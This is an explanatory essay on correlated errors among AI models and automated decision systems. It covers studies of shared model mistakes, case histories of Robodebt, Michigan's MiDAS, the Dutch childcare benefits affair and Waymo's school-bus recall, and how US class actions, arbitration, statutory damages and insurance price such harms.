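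The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of trivia questions built around common misconceptions. Models trained on the same internet texts are especially likely to share these misconceptions, so the correlations may be lower for other kinds of questions.

### Forecasts of real events

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, each from a different company, for probabilities on 568 questions about real events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, but the correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the 154 questions on which all three were extremely confident and right. Spiro estimates that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent models. The formula for equally correlated judges gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.18.

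Spiro compares the correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research and not from the same questions. The method also produces high correlations by itself, because it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If two strangers forecast the chance of heads in a series of coin tosses, each picking a random number between 30% and 70% for every toss, their errors have a correlation of about 0.95. Every head makes both forecasts too low, and every tail makes both too high. Some of the 0.77 must likewise come from events that nobody could have foreseen, and the study doesn't show how much.

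Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had passed into human forecasts, by comparing the crowd's forecasts on 179 questions before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 with its forecasts on the same questions in February 2023 or soon after. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but it had also moved towards what eventually happened. After allowing for that, Spiro detected no influence from the models. For every ten points between a model's forecast and the crowd's, the crowd moved an extra 0.2 of a point towards the model's, with a plausible range from −0.3 to 0.7.

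This is weak evidence that people are immune. Spiro calculates that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled. Their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models, so the forecasters had little reason to copy an AI system. The three models also did not exist in February 2023, so the forecasters could have copied only an earlier system, whose errors may have been different.

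It seems more likely that people influenced the models. Before ChatGPT, the crowd tended to overestimate the chance of an event in the same subject areas as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five areas. The models may have learned these habits from what people had written. Five areas are too few for us to be confident in this explanation, but if it is right, a person who checks a forecast with a model may get the same bias back and mistake it for confirmation.

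### Programs that fail together

Engineers worried about shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write a program for the same task, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This works well only if the programs fail on different inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption by having 27 programmers at two universities each write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

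In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that write and test software. They used 23 models and three programming languages, for 69 combinations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 preliminary tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

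One mistake caused most of this. The specification requires a check of whether three points can fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. These programs therefore reported that the points did not fit when they did. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents, and it caused failures on the same 419 inputs.

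Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 groups of three programs, taking the majority answer in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, but more than half of the original average came from one program with 10,469 failures, which the other two members of a group could outvote. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs (37.5%) contained the circle mistake, and that 31% of the groups fail because of it. Voting almost eliminated failures from faults that only one program had, but reduced failures from the shared fault by only about a sixth.

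In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks by having twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. They left out the problems that almost every program solved or almost none did, so their averages do not describe ordinary programming. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability, the chance of passing every test, from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, so five independent programs would have reached about 0.95. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of that gain. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference, even when the researchers asked for unconventional solutions.

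They also found that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, whereas the leaderboard studies by Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that accurate models erred more alike. The type of task may explain the difference. A multiple-choice question offers every model the same few wrong answers, but a program can go wrong in many ways, and a strong model avoids the simple mistakes that weak ones have in common. If so, better models may not share more errors in hiring or benefits decisions, even though they do on multiple-choice tests.

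### From test questions to decisions about people

The earliest measurements of outcome homogenization predate today's chatbots. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed comparing observed and expected systemic failures, and tested the idea on standard research datasets. Models trained on the same data consistently failed the same people more often than chance would predict, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed for models built on the same foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks), and depended considerably on how developers adapted it.

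Toups and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied systems already in commercial use. On 11 datasets of text, images and speech, they found that some cases were misclassified by every available system. When one supplier's system improved, it was mostly on cases that another supplier's system already got right, so the number of cases that every system got wrong rarely fell. A buyer who follows published accuracy scores could therefore see steady progress while the people whom every system misclassifies get no benefit.

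The researchers tested real products, but on collected datasets rather than the files of people awaiting a decision. Audits of live decisions could provide the missing evidence, and New York City's Local Law 144 already requires employers to have hiring tools audited. But Kim and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had done relatively little work on correlations across hiring models or the effects of several firms sharing one.

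The published figures could be too high or too low for such decisions. Two employers that use the same model may give it different instructions and pass marks, and so reject different people. But two lenders with unrelated models may both refuse a borrower because they bought the same faulty credit report, and comparing the models on test questions would not reveal this. Most of the models studied are also well behind the current leading ones, and the evidence conflicts on whether the errors of better models are more alike.

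More basically, measuring errors requires knowing the right answer. Castleman, Shen and colleagues point out in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that outside researchers lack a large collection of résumés whose true ranking is known and which the models have not seen in training. Employers learn how well the people they hired perform, but not how the people they rejected would have done, so if ten firms wrongly reject the same applicant, none has a record of the mistake. Benefits claims are easier to study because the rules define who is entitled, so experienced staff can decide a sample of the same files again and see which errors the models share.

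## Whether repeated errors are found and corrected sooner

Staff can find a model's mistakes by deciding old benefits claims a second time, but somebody has to order the check and act on the result. Mullainathan's argument that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people depends on both steps. Four well-known failures allow a rough test. The Australian and Michigan systems mainly applied fixed rules, the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from data, and Waymo's driverless taxis run on AI. The first three harmed people for years, while Waymo updated its whole fleet within two months of the first known incident.

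### Australia's averaged incomes

For more than four years, Australia ran an automated scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, known as Robodebt, that was similar to the irregular-payslip example. The tax office knew roughly what people had earned in a year, but their benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. The scheme spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period and compared the result with what each person had reported at the time.

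Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the other half. She truthfully reports no earnings in those 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the example simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
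|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$550 | A$125 |
| Benefit paid each fortnight | A$550 | A$550 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |

Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but few people on unemployment benefits do. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, three-quarters of the people affected received Newstart or Youth Allowance, the payments for unemployed people and for young people and students. Between 20% and 40% of people on those payments were also earning income.

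The scheme asked people to explain the discrepancy and recorded a debt if they did not supply enough information. Victims therefore had to find the error themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, because the scheme went back to 2010. The government then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Justice Beach, 2026), between July 2015 and November 2019 the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

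The fault soon became known. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. People also challenged their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review decisions on benefits. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that many tribunal decisions rejected averaging and that several oversight agencies held inquiries, yet the scheme continued. A tribunal decision cancelled one person's debt but left the formula in use for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, and the department did not risk a public ruling by appealing against them.

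The government also had legal advice that it could not lawfully claim a debt based on averaging alone. Justice Beach wrote that if this was not clear in March 2015, it certainly became clear by 2017, more than two years before the scheme ended. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. That month it faced a new class action and conceded a test case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato.

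The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, made 57 recommendations. Several address the failure to consider what one person's successful appeal meant for everyone else's debt. The commission recommended that the benefits agency alert senior officials to significant tribunal decisions and that the tribunal publish them. It also recommended that agencies disclose the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems.

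The government refunded or cancelled the debts, and on top of this it settled the class action in 2021 for about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence about what officials had known, and the claimants appealed the settlement. They now alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it. In September 2025, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* a further settlement of A$475 million, the largest for a class action in Australian history.

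The Federal Court approved the new settlement on June 23, 2026. It also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone in the class, because many deaths had a documented connection to a Robodebt claim. About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who accept a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, but those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. Assessing how averaging affected each person will have taken more than eight years, even though officials could stop the practice with one decision.

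### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to look for fraud. The software compared claimants' answers with employers' records. Like Robodebt, it could spread a person's earnings over weeks when they had not worked, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden wages.

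MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the software could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which a mismatch between two records cannot prove. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, so a person who had received $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest. The state collected by taking wages and tax refunds.

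The agency later checked 22,427 of the fully automatic findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. A wider review, completed in 2017, covered all findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It found errors in 85% of 40,195 fully automatic findings and in 44% of another 22,589 that involved employees. Employees may have received clearer cases, so their involvement may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the 44% error rate suggests that adding a person to the process does not reliably catch a model's errors. The state had falsely accused more than 40,000 people, and it refunded about $21 million.

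Claimants and their lawyers exposed the problem. A group sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped the fully automatic findings that August, after about 22 months. The next month Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the state had taken, filed a separate class action, Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency. The agency argued that he and others had missed the deadline for suing the state. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the deadline ran from the day the state took their money, not from the day it sent a notice.

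The court ruled again in 2022, by four votes to three, that the claimants could seek damages for a violation of their right to due process under the state constitution. Michigan then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped. The settlement covered about 3,000 people, because many of the others had lost no money or had already received refunds.

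### What the Dutch risk model did

Most of the financial damage in the Dutch childcare benefits affair came from the law and from the way officials and judges applied it. The algorithm often blamed for ruining thousands of families also wronged people.

Parents in the Netherlands can apply for an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 the tax authority scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, using a model trained on earlier cases. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, usually without knowing what had produced them. For some years the model included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as a factor. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

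The model had no effect on what happened after selection. Suppose a family's childcare costs €15,000, the allowance covers 80% of it, and the parents can show that they paid all but €500. A proportionate rule would reduce the allowance from €12,000 to €11,600, and the parents would owe €400. Dutch officials instead treated the allowance as all or nothing, so the parents would owe the full €12,000. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld that interpretation for years. Officials could also refuse a payment plan to parents they considered seriously at fault.

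In this example, removing the model would have changed which families officials examined, but an examined family would still have owed €12,000. Removing the all-or-nothing rule would have reduced the debt by 97%, even with the biased model in place. Officials also picked out many families without using the model. In one of the best-known groups, about 300 parents lost their allowances because officials suspected the childcare agency they used.

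Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of those parents, began challenging the decisions in 2014. In 2017 an internal legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, warned that the tax authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The national ombudsman criticised the authority later that year, in August. Journalists and two members of parliament kept pursuing the case, and in October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading. The tax authority stopped using the risk model in 2020.

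A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* that December, and the government resigned in January 2021. It had promised at least €30,000 to each parent recognised as a victim, and more than 40,000 had been recognised by 2025. The all-or-nothing rule began in 2005 and lasted about 14 years, so this human error took far longer to correct than the errors in Robodebt or MiDAS.

### Waymo and the school buses

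US states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's software made its cars stop, but it also had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on.

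Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers 3,067 vehicles and lists the estimated share with the defect as 100%. All the cars ran the same software, so the fault counted as a defect even in those that had never encountered a school bus.

The first known incident was on September 22, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Outsiders noticed the problem almost as quickly. Also on September 22, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus while students were getting off, and media coverage led the regulator to open an investigation on October 17, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. On October 30 the company decided not to wait for its next regular release, and it updated every affected car between November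 5 and 17, finishing 56 days after the first known incident. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after a software update meant to fix the problem, which weakens the case as evidence that uniform errors are easy to repair. When it announced the recall, Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

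The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on all 519 of its buses. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the bus drivers had reported no violations, and the district found them only when the Atlanta incident prompted it to check its footage. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports 24 violations by mid-January 2026. Five occurred between Waymo's November 5 letter about the update and a district memo of November 20, though some of those cars may not have had the update yet. But two or three more occurred after an early December test in which the district lent Waymo seven buses. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school, but the company refused.

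At least one later violation had a different cause. On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop. An update that removed the September fault could not have prevented the assistant's mistake. Since the cars can pass school buses for more than one reason, removing one cause does not show that they are safe.

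In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's update had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete. The query could lead to another recall, but NHTSA has not yet found that the update failed.

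"Most" is hard to interpret because the period after the update was much longer than the period before it. About nine school weeks passed between the faulty release and the end of the update, and roughly 35 more had passed by early November 2026. If 51% of the incidents came after the update, the weekly number fell by about 73%. If 80% did, it did not fall. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the regulator has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer. Waymo also drove many more miles in 2026, and more people were watching for violations, so a constant weekly number would still mean fewer violations per mile. The company told reporters that it had received no citations since March.

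Human drivers are one example of slow correction. Before Austin installed cameras in 2024 and began issuing fines, drivers illegally passed its school buses 10,000 to 12,000 times a year. The number has since fallen to a little over 7,000, a drop of roughly 30% to 40%.

Waymo's response to a second fault shows that a company can restrict a model before it knows how to repair it. Waymo had already recalled its cars once in 2026 over freeway construction zones, but the problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide soon afterwards. The latest recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo has not yet found a permanent remedy. Nobody could take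 that many human drivers off the freeways so quickly. Being able to stop every copy of a model at once may be a more dependable advantage than being able to fix them all.

### Why some warnings led to action

In all four cases, someone gave a clear warning long before the last victim received compensation, or before anyone could be sure the repair had worked. The cases differ much more in how long the operator took to respond.

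| System | Start | Clear public warning | Main change | Time from warning to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | End of 2016 | November 2019 | About 35 months |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | April 2015 | August 2015 | About 4 months |
| Dutch all-or-nothing rule | 2005 | August 2017 | October 2019 | About 26 months |
| Waymo's school bus fault | September 2025 | September 2025 | November 2025 | About 2 months |

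Which event counts as the warning is partly a matter of judgment. In all three benefits cases, individual claimants had complained earlier, and counting from those complaints would make the delays longer. The Waymo row also treats the update as the main change, although the regulator has not yet decided whether it was adequate.

Waymo's engineers had records of what the car and the bus were doing, so they could compare the two. The benefits systems also kept records, but in them an unanswered letter looked the same as an admitted debt. Suppose a system sends 1,000 false demands and 700 people don't reply. If it records those 700 as debts, a manager who checks the figures will think the programme is succeeding. An office can avoid this by regularly investigating a random sample of its decisions, including those that nobody challenged.

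Thousands of people had already complained about Robodebt, so more complaints would not have been enough to stop it. Somebody had to notice that the complaints had the same cause and stop the formula. The operator can also prevent outsiders from doing this. When Madeleine Masterton, an earlier Robodebt litigant, challenged the method in court in 2019, the government reduced her debt to zero, which left the court without a dispute to decide. In Austin, by contrast, one organisation held the footage for every bus and could see the pattern itself.

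US manufacturers must tell NHTSA about safety defects. This duty also made a difference, because it produced a public description of Waymo's fault and a date for the remedy, which allowed the regulator to count later incidents. The duty cannot explain the speed of the repair, because Waymo decided to declare a recall on December 2, two weeks after it finished the update. The investigation that began in October may have sped up the repair. The Australian department had no such duty to report, and the legal advice against averaging stayed inside the government. Agencies with the investigative powers that the FTC used against Rite Aid could have obtained similar material from a private company.

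The operators differed most in their incentives. Robodebt began as a budget measure, and every false debt that people paid counted towards its savings. MiDAS brought Michigan repayments and penalties, and the Dutch government expected its work against fraud to recover more than it cost. Waymo gained nothing when a car passed a school bus, and each violation exposed it to fines, bad publicity and the risk of hurting a child. It fixed the software quickly. But Waymo earned money by keeping its cars in service, and it behaved more like the benefits agencies when it refused to suspend service while the district doubted the fix.

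Four cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, particularly since Waymo had good records, a duty to report and little to gain from the error, so their effects can't be separated. Robodebt officials already had tribunal decisions and legal advice against averaging, so poor error detection does not explain the long delay. When a system brings in money for its operator, an outside body with the power to stop it would probably do more to speed up correction than another internal audit.

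### Faults that never make the news

These cases are a poor guide to how long a typical fault lasts. A vendor that corrects an error within days of noticing it rarely faces a lawsuit or a public inquiry. Failures become famous partly because they lasted long enough to hurt many people, so the famous ones are mostly those that were repaired slowly. Waymo's quick update is public largely because the law required a recall notice.

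Suppose 100 models each develop a fault that harms 500 people a month. Their operators fix 90 of the faults after one month, and the other ten last three years. If only those ten reach the courts or the newspapers, the public will think that model errors usually last three years, when 90% last a month. Mullainathan's claim would be right about most faults. But the 90 faults fixed after a month would harm 45,000 people, while the other ten would harm 180,000, or 80% of the total.

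Some faults also never come to light. An applicant whom a hiring model wrongly rejects has no debt notice to dispute and no camera footage to review. Such cases are missing from the list, and they could make the true average longer than the average for the famous cases. The same uncertainty applies to human errors, since nobody records how long a prejudiced manager or a misread rule goes uncorrected. Testing the claim properly would require operators to report every serious fault they find, with the dates when it began, was noticed and was corrected. Road safety law already requires much of this for defective cars.

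## Whether the sums owed match the harm

A company that expects to pay for all the harm its model causes has good reason to prevent an error whenever prevention costs less than the harm. If it expects to pay much less, it may leave a known fault in place, and if it expects to pay much more, it may keep a useful system off the market. US law can make companies pay too little or too much for the harm, depending largely on whether people can bring their claims as a group.

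Suppose a lender's model overcharges 200,000 borrowers by $60 each, so the harm is $12 million. If one borrower in a thousand sues and wins, the lender pays 200 people a total of $12,000, or 0.1% of the harm. Testing the model properly might cost $500,000, and a lender that considered only what it expected to pay out would skip the test. A class action for the full $12 million would make the test worth paying for.

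### Contracts that rule out group claims

Many companies prevent class actions by contract. Their terms require disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and include a class waiver, which makes each customer bring a claim alone.

In *AT&T Mobility LLC v. Concepcion* (2011), Vincent and Liza Concepcion complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it advertised as free. California courts generally refused to enforce contract terms that waived class proceedings when customers accused a company of deliberately cheating large numbers of people out of small sums. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrides that rule. The majority thought class proceedings would make arbitration slow and formal. It noted that the American Arbitration Association had opened 283 class arbitrations by September 2009,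 none of which had produced a final award on the merits.

The majority also thought the Concepcions' claim was likely to be resolved. AT&T had promised to pay the costs of any arbitration that was not frivolous. A customer who won more than the company's last written offer would receive at least $7,500 and double their lawyer's fees. These terms are generous to people who complain, but AT&T could avoid the $7,500 by refunding each of them $30.22. A lender with the same terms could refund its 200 complainants in full and keep 99.9% of the overcharge. The trial judge had praised AT&T's terms but still refused to enforce the waiver, because the company had not shown that individual arbitration would deter wrongdoing as well as class actions do.

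In Epic Systems v. Lewis (2018), the Court enforced similar clauses against employees, who had argued that labour law protects their right to sue together. But a clause binds only people who agreed to it, and someone who claims state benefits or walks past a shop's camera usually hasn't. Public penalties can also make a company pay when a waiver blocks private suits.

### Thousands of arbitrations at once

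Lawyers have responded with mass arbitration. They recruit thousands of people with the same complaint and file a separate case for each, so the company must pay thousands of fees.

In 2019 about 6,000 couriers for the delivery company DoorDash filed claims that it had wrongly treated them as contractors. The American Arbitration Association billed DoorDash $1,900 per case, nearly $12 million in all, and the company refused to pay. In February 2020 Judge William Alsup ordered it to arbitrate with 5,010 of them. He remarked on the irony that DoorDash now wanted a class action, which its contracts had denied the couriers. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021, after customers filed about 75,000 claims over its Echo speakers.

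At DoorDash's rate, 10,000 overcharged borrowers could cost the lender $19 million in fees before anyone heard a case, which is more than the total harm of $12 million. The fee is the same whether a claim is good or bad, so companies can fairly object that it pushes them to settle both. The American Arbitration Association has since replaced the early per-case charges in mass filings with a flat fee. Some companies now require claimants to proceed in batches, which can mean a long wait. Courts have not settled how far companies can go in resisting mass arbitration. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce the mass arbitration rules in Ticketmaster's terms, while the Seventh Circuit refused to make Samsung pay about $4 million in fees for more than 35,000 claims.

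Mass arbitration also helps only people who sign up, unlike most class actions for damages. It works when a company has many angry customers whom lawyers can find, but it doesn't help borrowers who never learn that a model overcharged them.

### When a statute sets the price of an error

Some statutes let people recover a fixed sum without proving how much they lost. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that wilfully breaks the rules on consumer reports, including tenant screening reports, owes each person between $100 and $1,000, or their actual loss. Wilful violations include reckless ones. A company that was careless owes only the actual loss.

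If a screening company's inaccurate reports cost 200,000 people $60 each, it would owe $12 million if it was careless, but between $20 million and $200 million, before any punitive damages, if it was reckless. Under TransUnion v. Ramirez, it would owe less if some of the reports were never sent to anyone.

An award larger than the loss may not be excessive. If only one such fault in ten reaches court, a company that pays ten times the harm in each of those cases will pay about the right amount on average. But legislators usually set the fixed sum with a single victim in mind and without estimating how many faults never reach court, so it would match the right multiple only by chance.

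The total grows even faster when a statute counts each use of a system as a separate violation. Illinois's biometric privacy law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. In 2023 the state's highest court held that the restaurant chain White Castle could violate the law every time it scanned an employee's fingerprint without proper consent. White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers, or about $1.8 million each. The court said that trial judges could award less, and in 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million.

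The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how large a penalty can be. In St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams (1919), a railway had overcharged two passengers by 66 cents each, and a court awarded each $75. The Supreme Court upheld the awards, although they were more than 110 times the loss, because legislators may consider the public's interest in obedience to the law and the countless opportunities to overcharge. It said a penalty would be unconstitutional only if it was "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable".

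Appeals courts have applied that test to large totals under the federal law on automated phone calls, which sets damages of $500 per call. The law now matters to companies that use AI agents, because regulators ruled in 2024 that it covers AI-generated voices. In Golan v. FreeEats (2019), the defendants had made about 3.2 million calls to promote a film and faced damages of $1.6 billion. The trial judge reduced this to $10 a call, or $32 million, and the Eighth Circuit agreed. In Wakefield v. ViSalus (2022), the Ninth Circuit told a trial judge to reconsider a $925 million award for 1.85 million calls. These rulings protect companies from the most extreme totals, but courts have given no formula that a company could use to calculate the limit in advance.

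### Why companies settle doubtful claims

The U.S. Supreme Court warned in Concepcion that even a small chance of a devastating loss can leave defendants "pressured into settling questionable claims". The Court was explaining why class arbitration, which allows only limited appeals, would be too risky for companies. But it noted that other courts had seen the same danger in class actions.

The arithmetic resembles that of correlated errors. Suppose the screening company faces 200,000 claims of $1,000 each, and has a 10% chance of losing any trial. Its expected loss is $20 million whether the claims are tried separately or together. In separate, independent trials, it would lose about 20,000 of them, and the total would rarely be more than a few hundred thousand dollars from $20 million. In a single class trial, it would lose either nothing or $200 million. A company worth $150 million might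 pay $30 million to avoid a one-in-ten chance of bankruptcy.

Only the extra $10 million is a clear overpayment. If ten companies each face such a claim and one of the ten claims is sound, settlements of $20 million each add up to the $200 million owed, although nine innocent companies pay most of it. Separate trials over one model would not be independent, because they would all depend partly on the same evidence about the same software.

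A real example is Rhone-Poulenc Rorer (1995), in which people with haemophilia sued the manufacturers of blood products that had infected them with HIV. The manufacturers had won 12 of the first 13 trials. Judge Richard Posner estimated that if the 300 pending suits went ahead separately, the companies might lose 25 and pay $125 million, while one class trial could expose them to $25 billion. The Seventh Circuit overturned the class certification, partly because it did not want a single jury to decide the fate of an industry. Since 1998 defendants have also been able to ask for an immediate appeal against certification, which reduces the pressure to settle before a higher court has reviewed it.

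### The right total and the right people

A class action can make a company pay the correct total even if individuals receive the wrong amounts. Suppose half of a lender's 200,000 borrowers lost $90 each and the other half lost $30 each. If the lender pays everyone $60, it pays $12 million, which equals the total harm, but each borrower receives $30 too much or too little.

*Personalized Class Actions*, a response to Salib's proposal for imitating juries with an algorithm, finds it mystifying that the Supreme Court lets defendants object to flat payments. A company that pays the right total has little to complain about, and refusing to certify a class usually leaves its members with nothing. In the example, paying nothing would leave each borrower's compensation off by $60 on average, twice the error of the flat payment. The argument weakens if many members lost nothing. If half the borrowers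 lost $120 and half lost nothing, a flat $60 is off by $60 for everyone, and paying nothing is off by the same amount on average. The flat payment would still make the lender pay for the harm, but half the money would go to borrowers the lender had not harmed.

The response suggests using a formula that gives each member a different amount, based on the facts that determine their loss, without first holding sample trials. This is fairly easy when a pricing model is faulty, because the lender can correct the model, rerun it on every stored application and refund the difference. That approach would not work for a rejected job applicant, whose loss depends on the other candidates, or for the psychiatric harm covered by the second Robodebt settlement.

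### The SafeRent settlement

Compensation for past losses does not protect the next applicant unless the company also changes the model. Louis v. SafeRent combined both remedies. SafeRent sells landlords a score for each prospective tenant, with a recommendation to accept or decline based on a threshold the landlord chooses. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, who had publicly funded housing vouchers, sued in Massachusetts in 2022. They alleged that the score counted credit history but ignored the vouchers, and so disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic voucher holders. According to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a page by Cohen Milstein, one of the firms that represented them, a voucher pays over 73% of the rent on average, which would leave the tenant owing about $540 a month for a $2,000 apartment.

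SafeRent argued, much as Workday does, that it should not be liable because landlords made the final decision, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley let the housing discrimination claims proceed, finding the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that landlords relied solely on the score. SafeRent then settled without admitting wrongdoing.

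The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) limits SafeRent's total payment to $2.275 million. Up to $1.1 million of that was for the plaintiffs' lawyers. The remaining $1.175 million also had to cover administration and any awards to Louis and Douglas, so if 1,000 people had valid claims, each would have received less than $1,175. Losing an apartment could easily cost a family more than that. But the plaintiffs might have lost at trial, and settlements normally pay less than the full harm to account for that risk.

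For five years, SafeRent must also change its reports:

- When a landlord uses its model for affordable housing, SafeRent may supply the underlying information but no score or recommendation of its own.
- When a landlord uses one of its other models, SafeRent may give a score only if the landlord certifies that the applicant does not currently receive a voucher.
- SafeRent may use a new score for voucher holders only if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organisation both sides accept, has found it valid for them.

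These changes may be worth more than the cash, because they protect people who apply later and would have no share in the fund. But SafeRent can still pass on an ordinary credit score from another company if it names the source, and a landlord can reject a voucher holder because of that score.

The *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) gave the court five years to enforce the agreement. It certified the classes for settlement only, so the case did not establish whether the claims could have been tried together. At trial, SafeRent could have argued that each landlord had its own reasons for refusing an applicant.

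### What insurers will cover

Many companies would pay for such claims partly through insurance, and linked errors are hard to insure. An insurer might have 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and almost never more than $140 million. If all the customers use one model with a fault that surfaces once a century, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing for 99 years and then owes $10 billion. A single $400 million factory fire is much easier to bear, because the insurer can share the cost with reinsurers, which insure other insurers, and one fire does not make fires at other customers' factories more likely.

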